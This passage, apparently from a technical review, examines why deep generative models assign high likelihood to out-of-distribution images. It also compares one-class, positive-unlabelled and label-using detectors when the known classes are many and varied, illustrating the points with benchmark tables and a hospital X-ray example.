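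Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one checks, such as the distance from the centre or the average coordinate. In the Gaussian example, a point whose coordinates are all exactly 1 lies at the expected distance of 55.4, so it passes the typicality test. But its average coordinate is 1, while the average coordinate of a sample has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.018. By that measure the point is 55 standard deviations out, and the centre, whose average is 0, is typical.

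### Simple images can win under a perfect model

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) proposed a more general explanation based on entropy, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, develop further. The average log-density that a model gives to images from q is −H(q) − KL(q‖p̂), where H(q) is the entropy of those images. Writing the same expression for familiar images and subtracting gives

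$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log\hat p]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log\hat p]=\mathrm{KL}(q\|\hat p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)+H(q)-H(p).$$

If this difference is negative, unfamiliar images have the higher average log-density. For a perfect model, p̂ = p and KL(p‖p̂) is zero, so the difference is negative whenever H(p) − H(q) is larger than KL(q‖p). This happens when the unfamiliar images are simpler, meaning that their distribution q has lower entropy than p, and the gap in entropy is larger than the divergence of q from p.

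Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.9. In each dimension, the unfamiliar distribution's entropy is lower by −ln 0.9 = 0.105, while its divergence from the familiar distribution is only 0.010. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference makes the average log-density of unfamiliar inputs about 292 higher than that of familiar ones. Using the true density as the detection score, without any estimation error, therefore gives an AUROC of practically zero. With ten dimensions, it would be 0.37.

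The figures for Glow allow a rough version of this calculation for real images. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave them 2.057 bits per dimension, which serves as an estimate of their entropy (strictly, an upper bound). Taking 3.464 as the estimate for CIFAR-10 makes house numbers simpler by about 1.41 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers 2.389 bits per dimension, about 0.33 more than their own model did. Over a whole image, this poorer fit lowers the log-likelihood of house numbers by about 1,000 bits, while their simplicity raises it by about 4,300 relative to CIFAR-10 images.

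The entropy account also explains why the paradox disappears when the datasets are swapped. A model trained on house numbers assigns lower density to photographs because they are both unfamiliar and more complex.

However, the equation holds for any model, good or bad, so it can't show that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would have the same problem. In the Gaussian example, the narrower distribution overlaps with the familiar one, but the true distribution of CIFAR-10 may contain no house numbers. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and KL(q‖p) would be infinite however simple the images are. We would then have to explain why the real model's divergence is only 0.33 bits per dimension.

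### Errors in the model, and which images benefit

Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the paradox to estimation error, according to the summary in Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* They argue against the typicality explanation. That explanation depends on the true training distribution having a high density where the unfamiliar images are, but a distribution of animals and vehicles presumably has no house numbers in it. Kim and Yoon cite the same work as showing that the paradox can occur under a perfect model. The two readings are compatible, because one can always construct outliers that overlap with the training data, as in the Gaussian example, and still doubt that house numbers are such outliers.

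A very small error in a model can make it rate unfamiliar images as more likely. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a total probability of 10^−100 and spreads it over them exactly as their own distribution does. This has no measurable effect on the training loss, and nobody would ever see a house number among the model's samples. The tiny probability adds 332 bits to the negative log-likelihood of each house number, which raises it from 2.057 to 2.17 bits per dimension, still far below the 3.464 of the photographs.

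This weakens one argument for typicality. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it assigns such images high density. One would expect this if house numbers were atypical under an accurate model, but also if the model misjudged their probability by a tiny amount.

Estimation error alone doesn't explain why it raises the likelihood of house numbers but not of static. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) suggest that normalizing flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other rather than what the image shows, and Kim and colleagues adopt this explanation. Many flow layers leave half of the pixels unchanged and use them to transform the other half. If the two halves interleave, an unchanged pixel often predicts the one next to it very well. This works on any smooth image, including a house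 number or a blank wall. Changing which pixels each layer leaves unchanged reduces the problem.

Newer models with a different design show the same tendency. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as the score. The score failed badly on close-ups of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

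Kim and Yoon showed how much low-level detail matters by adding Gaussian noise to house numbers, but not to the familiar images, and scoring both with Glow. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, raised the AUROC from near zero to almost 1. That much noise is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 256, which a person would hardly notice. The result fits the entropy account, because noise adds entropy, and it fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account equally well, because noise makes neighbouring pixels less predictable.

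### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh question the use of density even when the model is perfect. They propose that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer after the images are reversibly converted to another format. Density violates this principle because the conversion can stretch some regions of the data space and compress others, which changes their densities.

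Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, give a simple case in one dimension. Let x follow a standard Gaussian, and record y = e^(−x) instead. No information is lost, but the density becomes

$$p_Y(y)=p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|=p_X(x)\,e^{x}.$$

| x | Density of x | y | Density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 2.718 | 0.089 |
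| 0 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.368 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.135 | 0.399 |

The density is exactly right in both coordinate systems, but it ranks inputs by how close x is to 0 in the first and by how close x is to 1 in the second. If unfamiliar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, switching from the first to the second lowers the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.36.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, so its AUROC is 0.76 in both cases. Kasieczka and colleagues, who work on searches for new particles, confirmed the difference with trained networks on a two-dimensional version of the problem. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow both worked in the original coordinates, failed after one change of coordinates, and did worse than chance after another. A classifier trained to separate familiar data from a mixture containing 10% unfamiliar data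 did equally well in all three coordinate systems, which is a practical argument for learning from an unlabelled batch.

Typicality tests also depend on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh note that in coordinates where the density is constant, every input has exactly the expected log-density, so every input passes the test. They also show how to give each point any chosen density by altering only one coordinate of a high-dimensional input.

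These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't explain what happened with CIFAR-10, because Nalisnick and colleagues used ordinary pixels rather than coordinates chosen to make detection fail.

### Repairs and what they assume

**Likelihood ratios.** Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) subtract the log-density under a second, "background" model, trained on altered versions of the training images:

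$$s(x)=\log\hat p(x)-\log\hat p_{\text{bg}}(x).$$

One correction trains a second model on altered images and subtracts its log-likelihood from that of the original model. The alterations should destroy the content of the images but keep their general statistics, so that the subtraction removes the advantage of smooth images. This assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images share a background and that the two models make similar errors on it. The resulting ranking is the best possible only if the altered images also resemble the real outliers.

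**Complexity correction.** Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) use an image compressor such as PNG in place of the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits, the score is log₂ p̂(x) + L(x). Suppose a photograph takes 10,600 bits under the density model and 18,000 as a PNG file, while an image of a house number takes 7,300 and 12,000. The house number has the higher density, but the photograph has the higher corrected score, 7,400 against 4,700. The correction relies on the compressor capturing the kind of simplicity that raises the model's density. It can't help much if familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex.

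**Density of states.** Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2021) compute several statistics for each image, including its log-density, and fit a small density model to the values from familiar images. The detector flags images whose combination of values is rare under this model, so it can flag an image for unusually high density as well as unusually low density. This extends typicality to more than one property, but it works only if unfamiliar images have unusual combinations of the chosen statistics.

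Kim and Yoon compared repairs of all three kinds using the same type of flow, called ResFlow, and scoring one image at a time. The figures are AUROCs, with the familiar dataset named first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
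| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Typicality of the density | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Typicality in latent space | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.597 | 0.006 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.685 | 0.992 |

Every repair greatly improves the detection of house numbers, the example that made the paradox famous, but each does worse than plain density on at least one other pair of image sets. For instance, when the familiar images are digits and the unfamiliar ones are clothing, plain density scores 0.979 and the likelihood ratio scores 0.087. A hospital that doesn't know what a new disease will look like can't tell whether a repair would help or hurt.

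The flow maps each image to a point z, and latent-space typicality checks whether z lies about √d from the centre, as samples from a standard Gaussian do. An AUROC of 0.006 means that clothing images almost always landed closer to this distance than the digits the flow was trained on. A perfect flow would place the digits at about this distance, so the result is good evidence of estimation error.

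An earlier version of the test in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments was just as erratic. With models trained on clothing, it flagged 96% of pairs of letter images but no batches of digits, even batches of 25. One possible reason is that training doesn't force the points z to follow a Gaussian exactly.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, is designed to raise the entropy of unfamiliar images before scoring them. For each input image, it uses an image classifier trained on ImageNet to find the familiar image with the most similar features. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the input, where λ is that similarity, and computes the density of the noisy image. The standard deviation is 0.04 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for a similarity of 0.6.

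The AUROC was 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against faces, and it was above 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets that Kim and Yoon tested. Two further results suggest that nearly all of this performance comes from the classifier. Using λ alone as the score, without any density model, gave 0.995 and 0.989 on the same two pairs. And when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the results were as good as before. A flow gives stronger noise a lower density, so the final score mostly reflects how much noise the method added.

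They also simulated a weaker classifier, whose λ had an AUROC of 0.76. With house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.82. But plain density had an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair, so adding noise made the flow a much worse detector.

The experiments support the entropy explanation of what the flow's density measures, but they don't show that correcting for entropy makes density a good detector without another network.

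### Densities over learned features

If local pixel detail causes the paradox, a density model fitted to a classifier's features should show it less, because those features have lost much of that detail. Results from Järve and colleagues support this. Their diffusion model, fitted to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. The flow fitted to pixels scored 0.026, although the two experiments differ in more than their inputs.

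This supports both Kirichenko and colleagues' account and the argument from coordinates. It doesn't show that density works in feature space generally, because the same approach was barely better than chance on near OOD images for ImageNet-200. The density of the final latent point alone, without the correction for stretching, did slightly better there than the full density, at 0.591 against 0.522. It also beat the full density on near OOD images for CIFAR-10, at 0.894 against 0.873, but not for CIFAR-100.

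Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution images, except on ImageNet-200. Li and colleagues found the opposite on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis method and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At every step, the model fitted held-out familiar images worse, but its AUROC on images of new classes rose.

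They saw a less regular version of this with normalizing flows of different sizes, trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors. As the fit improved, detection got better at first but eventually got worse.

These findings are evidence against the idea that detection will improve automatically as generative models improve. But they don't rule out estimation error, since a Gaussian with the wrong covariance could still be closer to the true density in regions without familiar images. The two groups also used different features, models and outliers, and the exception in Järve and colleagues' results was their most varied dataset, the one closest to the full ImageNet.

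Li and colleagues give another reason an accurate density can mislead, one that doesn't depend on pixels or estimation. Suppose the training data has as many cats as dogs, but the cats belong to ten breeds and the dogs to 1,000. An accurate model of the breeds assigns each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed, so every dog looks more unfamiliar than every cat. That difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other animals, so a less detailed model of just "cat" and "dog" would be more useful. In the hospital, a known disease with many visual variants could look unfamiliar in the same way.

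### Why tables of data rarely show the paradox

Kim and colleagues looked for the paradox in tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements, not an image. They trained a simple normalizing flow on 47 datasets and flagged rows with low density. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset (0.465), where most of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5. The flow had the highest average AUROC of all the methods, 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836.

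They also defined the paradox formally, and under that definition it never occurred. The definition is strict because it requires every detector that beats the flow to do so by a wide margin, so a single narrow winner rules the paradox out. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that strictness, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. A more relevant caveat is that they chose each method's settings by its average AUROC across these same datasets, which a user without labelled anomalies couldn't do.

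One likely reason is that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns. In the narrower Gaussian example, the same difference in spread gives an AUROC of 0.37 in ten dimensions and almost zero in 3,072. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced images to fewer, roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Using fewer dimensions therefore weakened the effect of entropy in both directions, as the entropy explanation predicts, but house numbers still usually received higher density than the photographs.

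The other reason they give is that columns in a table depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. They estimated how many dimensions each dataset effectively occupies. For four image datasets, this was at most 2% of the number of pixel values, while for four of the tables it was between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, since a flow can't gain much from predicting one column from the next if the columns are only weakly related. But the image datasets differ from the tables in dimension as well as in how strongly their features are related, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

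## What happens to one-class and positive-unlabelled learning when the known classes are many and varied

One-class and positive-unlabelled (PU) methods avoid estimating a density, but Țifrea and colleagues expect them to struggle when the familiar data contain many diverse classes, because it is hard to represent all of the familiar data and nothing else. A hospital's archive may well be this varied, since its ten lung conditions can look quite different.

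### One centre for several clusters

Suppose a single measurement summarises each X-ray, and two known conditions occupy the intervals from −6 to −4 and from 4 to 6. A detector that accepts everything within some distance of one centre needs a radius of 1 to cover either condition alone, but a radius of 6 to cover both. Two thirds of the range it then accepts contains no X-rays of either condition. An X-ray measuring 0, at the centre, would get the best possible score, although it is at least 4 units from any X-ray of a known condition.

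Lin, Chen and Chen (2024), in *Feature Purified Transformer With Cross-level Feature Guiding Decoder*, similarly argue that a single Gaussian widens as classes are added and so accepts more outliers. One Gaussian per class would not widen in this way.

A flexible feature map can also avoid the problem. The function φ(x) = |x| maps both conditions to the range between 4 and 6. A centre of 5 and a radius of 1 cover that range exactly, and an input of 0 is five units from the centre. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, some function always sends all the familiar ones to a single point and the others elsewhere, however many clusters there are.

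The difficulty is that training may not find such a function. Deep SVDD's loss mainly measures how close the training inputs are to one centre. The variance of the inputs shows which differences matter most to this loss:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within clusters}+\text{variance between cluster centres}.$$

If X-rays are spread evenly within each interval, the variance within each condition is 1/3 and the variance between the two conditions is 25. The difference between the conditions therefore accounts for nearly 99% of the average squared distance from the overall centre, so the network can reduce its loss most by discarding whatever distinguishes the known conditions.

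Those may be the same features that would reveal a new disease. Suppose a second measurement is close to 1 for every chest X-ray and 3 for a foot. A linear network would give the first measurement a weight of zero and keep the second. It would still reject the foot, but it would treat a new pneumonia at 0 on the first measurement as normal. By this reasoning, merging classes should harm detection of near OOD inputs most.

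### Merging classes in experiments

Park, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, trained detectors on the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 without labels and used the four kinds of vehicle as outliers. They then swapped the two groups, and ran similar tests on handwritten digits grouped by shape. They also ran the usual one-class test, in which one class is known and all the others are outliers. In the table below, the single-class figures are averages over the classes in each group, and all figures are AUROCs:

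| Known classes | Deep SVDD, single class | Deep SVDD, merged | One-class SVM, single class | One-class SVM, merged | Self-made labels, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals | 0.619 | 0.527 | 0.608 | 0.677 | 0.728 |
| Four vehicles | 0.692 | 0.650 | 0.607 | 0.519 | 0.749 |
| Digits 0, 3, 8 | 0.946 | 0.817 | 0.902 | 0.699 | 0.940 |
| Digits 1, 4, 7 | 0.964 | 0.822 | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.961 |
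| Digits 2, 5, 6, 9 | 0.938 | 0.697 | 0.865 | 0.548 | 0.926 |

Deep SVDD got worse on every group when the classes were merged, and on animals it was barely better than chance. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) got worse on four groups but improved on animals, possibly because merging also changed the outliers. When only cats are known, dogs count as outliers, but when all animals are known, only vehicles do. Deep SVDD got worse even though this change should have made the merged test easier.

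The last column is for Park and colleagues' own method, which creates artificial class labels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, first learns features without labels. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into ten clusters by their features, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict each image's cluster. The score is ODIN's version of softmax confidence. The classifier can't discard the differences between clusters, because it uses them to predict the cluster.

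This method beat Deep SVDD on all five merged groups but did worse on single digits, averaging 0.910 against Deep SVDD's 0.948. The geometric argument predicts this pattern. However, the two methods also differ in their networks and scores, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) still uses self-made labels, to detect defects such as a juice bottle whose fruit icon doesn't match the colour of the juice. The icon and the colour are each normal on some bottle, so a detector that treats all bottles as one class may accept the combination. The method clusters the normal images and makes each cluster a class if the clusters are well separated, not too small and stable under resampling. It found four clusters of juice bottles, two of them for banana juice, but the extra split is harmless because both clusters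 count as normal.

In Park and colleagues' results on traffic signs, having more known classes didn't always make detection harder. Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.734 when the known classes were 15 kinds of warning sign, but only 0.577 when they were eight speed limits. On the warning signs, it also beat self-made labels, which had an AUROC of 0.649. Warning signs mostly share a shape and a coloured border, so 15 classes of them may vary less than six kinds of animal.

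### Adding classes also changes the outliers

Singh, Luo and Li (2021), in *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, varied the number of known classes directly. They used FashionMNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing, and treated the remaining kinds as outliers. The figures are mean AUROCs over different choices of known classes:

| Method | Two known classes | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.652 |
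| DROCC | 0.816 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| DeepMAD, which uses labels | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.761 |

Deep SVDD and DROCC, which trains against artificial negatives close to the data, treat all known classes as a single class. DeepMAD trains a separate network for each class. Each network learns to place its own class close to a centre and push the other known classes away from it.

Part of the decline would occur even if variety among the known classes didn't affect the detector, because adding known classes makes it more likely that an outlier closely resembles one of them. Every kind of clothing has a closest relative among the other nine, such as T-shirts for shirts. The chance that an outlier's closest relative is a known class is 2/9, or 22%, with two known classes, 56% with five and 100% with all nine.

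In a test on recyclable rubbish, Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 0.579 when four kinds of recyclable were the known classes and the fifth was the outlier. With all five kinds known and assorted trash as the outlier, its AUROC was 0.901. It did much better even with more known classes because the trash looked very different from all of them.

Changes in the outliers can't explain all of Deep SVDD's decline on FashionMNIST, though. DeepMAD was tested on the same outliers, but its AUROC fell by only 0.07 between two and nine known classes, compared with 0.20 for Deep SVDD. This comparison is better evidence for the diversity problem than Deep SVDD's decline alone.

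### Whether one pooled detector beats one per class

One way to avoid a single centre is to train a one-class detector for each known class and flag an image only if all of them reject it. Singh and colleagues claim to prove that this gives a lower AUROC than training one detector on all the classes together.

The proof doesn't establish this. It multiplies the separate detectors' probabilities and rescales the result, then sets the pooled detector's outlier probability equal to the average of the separate detectors' outlier probabilities. Training on pooled data doesn't make that true, and what a pooled detector learns is the point in dispute.

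Even if the pooled detector did compute this average, the conclusion wouldn't follow. For example, two detectors might give a familiar X-ray probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to their classes, and an unfamiliar one 0.6 and 0.6. Singh and colleagues' rule for separate detectors correctly gives the familiar X-ray a lower probability of being an outlier (0.10) than the unfamiliar one (0.25). Averaging reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the familiar X-ray and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one. The product in the proof shrinks as classes are added, but that alone doesn't change the AUROC.

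Their experiments give the claim some support. On CIFAR-10, the lowest and highest AUROC over different choices of known classes were both higher for pooled DROCC than for separate DROCC detectors. For Deep SVDD, pooling raised the highest AUROC but lowered the lowest, whether there were two, five or nine known classes. These ranges don't show which version was better on average.

Using separate detectors may explain DROCC's results, because each network measures distance on its own scale and one loosely fitted network can make the whole group accept outliers. DeepMAD also uses one network per class, yet it generally did better than either version of the other two methods. The important difference may be whether each network learns to tell its class from the others.

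### Positive-unlabelled learning on half of the classes

PU learning needs only a boundary between known and new inputs, so it doesn't have to bring the known classes together. The boundary can still be complicated if there are many clusters.

How complicated the boundary must be depends on how the known and new clusters are arranged. A single threshold can separate known clusters at 1, 2 and 3 from new ones at 4, 5 and 6, but not known clusters at 1, 3 and 5 from new ones at 2, 4 and 6. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) tests both kinds of arrangement with a linear classifier on simulated data. Adding clusters did little harm when the two groups sat on opposite sides of a threshold, but when they alternated, even a few clusters pushed accuracy towards chance. A neural network can draw a more complicated boundary, but it needs enough examples to find where each cluster ends.

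Țifrea and colleagues tested PU learning on images by treating half of a dataset's classes as known and the other half as new. For each dataset, the detectors had 20,000 labelled images of known classes and an unlabelled batch of 5,000, half of it new. The PU method was nnPU, with the true share of familiar images supplied. The figures are AUROCs on separate test images:

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
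|---|---|---|---|
| nnPU | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Two-class classifier, labelled images against batch | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary ensemble, without the batch | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ERD, using labels and the batch | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

nnPU was the best of the four on house numbers but almost useless on CIFAR-100, even though half of the images in its batch were of the kind it had to detect.

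### How disagreement between classifiers uses the labels

The last row is Țifrea and colleagues' own method, ERD (ensembles with regularized disagreement). It starts with several copies of a classifier already trained on the known conditions. Each copy continues to train on the correctly labelled archive, but also trains on the whole unlabelled batch, with a single made-up label for every X-ray in it. For example, the label might be influenza for one copy, tuberculosis for another and emphysema for a third.

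A copy learns its made-up label for the new disease quickly, because nothing in the archive contradicts it. Familiar X-rays in the batch get the same made-up label, but the archive contains many similar images with the correct one. They therefore act like labelling mistakes, which networks usually learn late in training. Țifrea and colleagues stop training when accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest, because the copies would otherwise start to give familiar images their made-up labels too.

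At the right moment, the copies agree about known conditions but not about the new one. The score, which is higher for unfamiliar images, is the average difference between the K copies' label probabilities:

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\;\frac12\sum_k\bigl|p^{(i)}_k(x)-p^{(j)}_k(x)\bigr|.$$

Suppose there are three conditions and three copies. Each copy gives a new pneumonia a probability of 90% for that copy's own made-up label and 5% for each of the other two. Every pair of copies differs by 0.85, so the score is 0.85. For a familiar case of tuberculosis, two copies might give probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, and the third 20%, 75% and 5%, which makes the score 0.10.

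Averaging the copies' probabilities before measuring uncertainty can hide disagreement that comparing the copies in pairs would show. With all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the new images, five copies scored 1.00 with the pairwise measure and 0.36 with the entropy of their average prediction. One likely reason is that when all five copies are confident, the entropy of their average is at most about 2.3 bits, and a familiar image that might belong to six or more classes can exceed that.

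ERD does not have to treat the known conditions as one class, so it does not need to discard the differences between them. Țifrea and colleagues also prove that, for a two-layer network, a suitable stopping time exists if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. A class may consist of several clusters, so variety alone does not invalidate this result.

However, the proof allows a smaller share of wrong labels as the number of classes grows, from at most 6.25% of a cluster when there are five classes to about 0.5% when there are 50. In the experiments on half of the classes, the made-up labels are wrong for about 11% of the images in most known classes. ERD therefore does better on these datasets than the theory can guarantee or explain.

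### What the comparison leaves unproved

nnPU's AUROC falls from 0.96 on house numbers to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100, but increasing variety may not be the cause. The number of known classes can't explain the first and largest drop, because the house-number and CIFAR-10 tests both have five. Variety within classes may explain it, since photographs of birds vary more than photographs of the digit 2, but the CIFAR-10 photographs may also just be harder to recognise. The further drop on CIFAR-100 may come from having more known classes (50) or from having only 400 labelled images per class, a tenth as many as in the CIFAR-10 test.

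The two-class classifier is further evidence that something else was wrong with nnPU. It had the same known classes and the same kind of batch, and didn't use class labels, yet it scored 0.85 on CIFAR-10. It also distinguished all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from house numbers perfectly. A detector can therefore learn a boundary without class labels even when the known classes are varied, if the outliers are far enough away.

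The way Țifrea and colleagues tuned nnPU may have contributed to its poor results. They chose its learning rate and another setting by accuracy on held-out images that were all familiar. Tuning only on familiar images is a realistic restriction, but it can select a bad detector, because one that accepts everything gets a perfect score. The same procedure worked well for house numbers.

Apart from its use of labels, ERD differs from nnPU by combining several networks and starting from a trained classifier. Starting from a trained classifier doesn't seem to explain ERD's advantage, because three copies trained from scratch did at least as well, with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.84. The comparison still doesn't isolate the value of labels. A cleaner test would keep the images, outliers and networks the same and vary only whether training uses the class labels.

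Labels also don't guarantee that ERD will work on the problem that motivated it. Țifrea and colleagues tested it on two collections of chest X-rays that included conditions absent from the labelled data. Its AUROC was 0.77 on one and 0.46 on the other, slightly worse than guessing. Half of the images in each batch showed new conditions, a much larger share than a hospital would normally see.

### Contrastive features and pretraining

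If the problem is that one-class training discards useful features, another way of learning them, such as contrastive learning, might help. Contrastive learning gives a network less reason to make all the familiar images look alike. In the published results that Țifrea and colleagues collected, the contrastive method CSI had an AUROC of 0.92, the same as ERD, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the new data.

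Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, provide a comparison in which the known classes change but the outliers stay the same. They averaged AUROCs over the same five sets of far OOD images for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which have the same number of training images.

| Method | Ten known classes | A hundred known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.911 | 0.756 |
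| CSI | 0.969 | 0.814 |
| Nearest neighbours on contrastive features | 0.980 | 0.863 |

All three methods got worse with a hundred classes, and CSI's AUROC fell by about as much as softmax confidence's. So greater variety also hurts an ordinary classifier trained with labels, not just methods that learn a boundary. This test doesn't show how contrastive features would do without labels, because the CSI model was also trained to classify the images. As in the test on half of the classes, each CIFAR-100 class also has only a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class.

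Pretraining can change which dataset is harder. Țifrea and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on the known half of each dataset. It scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10's photographs but only 0.89 on house numbers, again with five known classes in each test.

They attribute this to ImageNet-21k containing the CIFAR classes, which means the pretrained network has already learned features that distinguish the "new" ones. On the new lung conditions in the two X-ray collections, the same approach reached only 0.54, even though Țifrea and colleagues reported whichever of three scores worked best. Whether varied classes cause trouble therefore depends heavily on whether the features already separate them from the outliers.

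### One model for many products in industrial inspection

Pooling classes saves factories the expense of training and maintaining a separate detector for every product. Many inspection systems rebuild an image or its features and flag the parts where the reconstruction differs from the original. With varied products, the network may simply learn to copy its input, so it rebuilds defects as faithfully as everything else and can't detect them. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the identical shortcut.

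The UniAD model makes copying harder. It can't use a feature or its neighbours to rebuild that feature, and it also trains to restore noisy features. A single UniAD model for the 15 product types in the MVTec AD dataset reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.881 for the next-best method. *Dinomaly* (2024) reports the common belief that diverse normal patterns cause this copying by making the network generalise to unseen patterns.

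Pooling classes doesn't have to reduce performance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection*, store normal features on a grid and interpolate between them. Their single model for all 15 products detected defects better than the best methods that used a separate model for each product.

*BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) separates two ways a pooled model can fail. It copies defects if it keeps too much information, and confuses one product with another if it keeps too little. To address both, BoRAD divides the variance as in the two-cluster example. During training, it learns a set of typical features, called prototypes. One part of the loss reduces variation around each prototype, and another preserves the differences between prototypes. The method needs no product labels.

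BoRAD's AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.991. The same network without the added training terms reached 0.982, so the network itself accounted for most of the improvement over UniAD. On Real-IAD, which has 30 product types, BoRAD scored 0.874, below the 0.901 of OmiAD, the best method in the comparison. BoRAD scored 0.955 on VisA, lower than on MVTec AD, even though VisA has 12 product types and MVTec AD has 15. The number of products therefore doesn't determine the difficulty here either.

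These results answer the objection only in part, because most of the tests evaluate one product at a time. A scratched bottle has to score as less familiar than a good bottle, but it doesn't have to score as less familiar than a good cable. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) reports a noticeable drop in performance for existing methods when the test mixes all products. A hospital that uses one threshold for all its X-rays faces this mixed case.

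Industrial defects also differ from new classes because they are usually small faults in a known object, while the outliers in the CIFAR tests are entirely different objects. Lin and colleagues argue that methods designed for defects therefore do poorly on new classes. A new pneumonia is a new class, but it may resemble a defect in appearing only as unusual shadows in an otherwise ordinary X-ray. Hoang and colleagues warn that BoRAD may be less effective at finding anomalies that closely resemble normal features.

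Some of this work has returned to using class labels. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) argues that pooled models should use the product categories, which a factory usually already knows.

### Combining labels with unlabelled data

Medix, like ERD, uses both class labels and an unlabelled batch, but it first tries to pick out the batch's unfamiliar images. It trains a classifier on labelled images and computes each image's loss gradient, the direction in which that image would change the network's weights. It averages these gradients to get a reference. For each image in the unlabelled batch, Medix computes the gradient using the classifier's predicted label. It then takes the median of each gradient component across the batch.

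Outliers pull this median away from the reference. Medix repeatedly removes the images whose absence would bring the median closest to the reference, and stops when further removals make little difference. A second network then learns to classify the labelled images and to distinguish them from the removed ones. Unlike nnPU, Medix doesn't need the share of familiar images in the batch as an input.

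Abbas and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 0.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 5.4% with CIFAR-100. WOODS, an earlier method that also uses labels and a batch, had 3.4% and 6.7%. Nearest neighbours on contrastive features, which doesn't use a batch, had 10.3% and 46.4%. On these tests, then, detectors with both labels and a batch kept the error rate low even with a hundred varied classes.

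The tests were favourable to the method, however. All the outliers were far OOD images, such as house numbers and textures, and half of each batch was the same kind of outlier as the test. Abbas and colleagues also chose the method's settings to maximise detection performance. The main comparison includes no PU method that ignores class labels, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the labels and how much from the batch.

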